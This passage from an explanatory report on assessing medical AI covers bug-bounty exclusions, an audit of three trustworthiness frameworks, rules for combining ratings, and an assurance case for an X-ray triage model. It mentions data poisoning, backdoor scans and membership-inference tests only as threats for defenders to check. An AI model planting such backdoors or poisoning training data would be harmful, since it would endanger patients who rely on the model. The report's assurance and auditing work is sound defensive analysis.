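| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Most of these exclusions fit the narrow scope. A hallucination needs no attacker, and according to Amazon's policy, such issues may have no clear security impact. Jailbreaking fits less well because it involves an attacker. Google excludes it for practical reasons, including that it affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Google has a separate reporting channel for abuse risks, so a report outside the security team's scope can still reach someone. The counts are small, and a company may exclude a flaw to avoid paying for reports rather than because of how it defines security.

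### An audit of three broad frameworks

A joint assessment could also treat security too lightly. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three frameworks that each cover many properties: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the European Commission expert group's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Many organisations use such documents as security guides, although the documents were not written mainly for that purpose.

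Five researchers read the frameworks line by line and recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security and perhaps expose data. For example, the British toolkit suggests mapping how data flow through a system but doesn't require it. The researchers worked independently before comparing notes, and their agreement was high (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, and the researchers kept a concern from that subset only if at least three experts accepted it.

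The researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the British toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They scored each one by multiplying its likelihood, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4. The most common cause, with 60 concerns, was a process that the framework didn't define well enough for anyone to carry out securely.

NIST's framework covers more ground than the others, which gives auditors more to object to, so these totals don't show that it is the least secure. The method is adapted from an earlier audit that found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards, so AI frameworks are not alone in drawing long lists of objections.

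The percentages in the audit are less reliable than the counts. It reports a "compliance-security gap" of 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the British toolkit, and defines the gap as the share of concerns that are high or extremely high risk. But the counts give different figures:

NIST: (19 + 30) ÷ 78 ≈ 63%

ALTAI: 17 ÷ 28 ≈ 61%

British toolkit: (3 + 16) ÷ 30 ≈ 63%

On these figures, the three frameworks are almost level. The researchers counted only the problems they found, so the percentages don't measure how many of an AI system's risks a framework leaves open, although the audit's summary suggests they do. One table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The researchers acknowledge other limits, including the small panel of experts, the subjective risk ratings and the lack of an estimate of how many problems they had missed.

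The audit also shows how broadly "security" can be defined. The researchers included a lack of transparency that confuses users among the security concerns in ALTAI. Their example is the algorithm that predicted British students' grades in 2020, which caused outrage because people thought the grades unfair. Fixing that algorithm would have been worthwhile, but no attacker was involved, and the fix would not have prevented unauthorized access to a computer system.

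The audit gives hospitals some reason not to assume that a broad framework covers security in enough detail just because it lists security. It can't show that separate assessment works better, because the researchers didn't apply the same method to a dedicated AI security standard.

None of these studies directly compared joint and separate assessment. To do so, researchers could prepare copies of a triage model with known problems, such as wrong labels, backdoors and misleading heat maps. In some copies, fixing one problem would cause another. Some teams would assess the properties together and others separately, all for the same number of hours, and the researchers would count the problems found and the false alarms. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) notes a related gap in the literature, which tends to treat each property as a target and rarely covers how organisations manage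 when they can achieve each one only in part.

### Combining the results

Even if everybody agreed to assess the properties together, the verdict would depend on how they combined the results. Suppose a joint team rates the triage model from 0 to 10 and gives it 9 for security, 9 for explainability and 3 for data quality. The average is:

(9 + 9 + 3) ÷ 3 = 7

If the pass mark is an average of 6, the model passes with its bad labels. If the team requires at least 6 on each property, the model fails. The table compares both rules with an assessment that covers only security:

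| Properties assessed | Average of at least 6 | At least 6 on each property |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Pass | Pass |
| Security, explainability and data quality | Pass | Fail |

Widening the scope of the assessment makes no difference under the averaging rule. A hospital that included data quality would buy the same model as one that never asked about the labels. Three separate assessors who each required a score of at least 6 would reject the model, as the stricter joint rule does.

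An average also makes a low score harder to see as more properties are added. If the team added seven properties and the model scored 9 on all of them, its average would rise to 8.4 with the labels as bad as before. Poor security could be hidden in the same way. A model with 3 for security and 9 for the other two properties also averages 7, so the system would be certified for its good data and clear explanations even though it is easy to attack.

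Weights help less than one might expect. If data quality has weight w and the other two properties share the rest, the score is:

9 × (1 − w) + 3 × w = 9 − 6w

This falls below 6 only if w is more than one half, so the labels could make the model fail only if data quality counted for more than security and explainability together. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that such weights and rules depend on who designs the scheme, and argues that designers should declare and justify them so that oversight bodies can audit them.

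Some people want a single result because it makes systems easy to compare. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification that would let buyers, consumers and governments rank systems by trustworthiness. Ranking is simple when one system is better on every property. Otherwise somebody has to decide how to weigh security against data quality, and a hospital and a film recommendation service would reasonably decide differently.

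The stricter rule also has a drawback, because it can reject a good model over an error in one rating, and such errors are most likely where the measures are weakest. Suppose a model deserves 7 for explainability, but assessors' ratings can be off by two points. One team might give it 5 and reject it. Under the averaging rule, the same mistake would lower the total by only two thirds of a point. Weak measures of explainability therefore matter most under the rule that protects patients from bad labels. It would be sensible to replace the rating with a test that has its own pass mark, such as how many of the model's wrong scores doctors correct.

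### An assurance case for the X-ray model

An assurance case allows assessors to share evidence while keeping their verdicts separate. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The writer breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Safety engineers have long used such cases, and ISO 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, now requires a cybersecurity argument.

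For the hospital, the main claim could be that the model is fit to sort the radiologist's list of adult patients, using X-rays taken on the hospital's own scanners, with a radiologist still reading every X-ray. Khlaaf calls such a description of operating conditions an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. Everyone assessing the model has to use the same one, because if the data specialist assumed adult patients and the security tester used children's X-rays, their results wouldn't support the same claim.

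The argument could then divide as follows:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are accurate enough for triage | Provenance records; a sample that radiologists reread | Radiologist and data specialist |
| The data include enough patients of each age | Provenance records; accuracy for each age group | Data specialist |
| Nobody has poisoned the training data | Provenance records; access logs; signed hash values; a backdoor scan with a known detection rate | Security tester |
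| Outsiders can't learn patients' data from scores or heat maps | Attempts at membership inference and similar attacks | Security tester |
| Doctors can use the reasons for a score | A trial with old X-rays, some of them wrongly scored | Specialist in how clinicians use software |

The provenance records support three claims, but each assessor uses them differently. For every X-ray, the records might list the clinic, the scanner, the patient's age, the labelling method and the people who could change the file. The radiologist would look at the labelling method and reread more of the X-rays labelled by a program. The security tester would look at who had access and when.

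A gap in the records can also affect some claims more than others. The clinic, for example, can't say who handled its 2,000 X-rays. If radiologists reread 200 of them and find six wrong labels, they can estimate an error rate of about 3% and decide whether to accept it. Rereading is much less useful for checking the poisoning claim, because an attacker may have altered the images and left the labels correct. The security tester might therefore reject X-rays that the radiologist would keep. But the claim about patients' ages depends on the same X-rays, so that claim would need checking again if they were dropped. Anyone who follows the argument can see this connection, which separate reports would not show.

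When claims share evidence, one false record can undermine several of them at once. The case therefore needs a further claim that the provenance records are complete and genuine. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes CASCADE, an approach that includes such claims. Some concern whether the argument covers everything relevant at each level (completeness). Others concern how certain the evidence makes a claim (confidence), and these need evidence of their own. To check its records, the hospital could compare a sample of them with the clinics' appointment systems.

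Assessors also have to weigh the evidence as a whole, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) argues. Suppose a scanner known to miss one backdoor in ten finds none. That might be reassuring if the hospital knows where its data came from and few people could have changed them. If half the X-rays came from strangers, the same result would be much less reassuring.

Different specialists can write different parts of an assurance case. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) describes pyAC, a tool that lets data scientists build the argument about test data in the software they already use. Safety engineers could then keep the case for the whole system in their own tools. A security certificate could cover only the claims about poisoning and leaks, so any presumption of conformity would be limited to cybersecurity.

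An assurance case's main claim holds only if all its smaller claims do, so the case works like the rule that requires a 6 on each property. But it doesn't need a common scale. The claim about labels can have a maximum error rate and the claim about poisoning a minimum detection rate, so assessors don't have to weigh wrong labels against backdoors.

The supplier usually writes the first version of the case, and its argument can be convincing but still wrong. An independent reviewer has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. A full case would also take a small company a lot of work, though the company could reuse much of the material when it updates its model.

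For the hospital's present model, the writer would lack evidence for the label claim and the claim about doctors. CASCADE treats missing evidence as a sign either that the argument isn't detailed enough or that the developers need to change the system. The hospital's developers would need to correct the labels and find a better way to give reasons. The security tester's findings could remain valid in the meantime, but correcting the labels means retraining the model, and the backdoor scan would then have to be run again.
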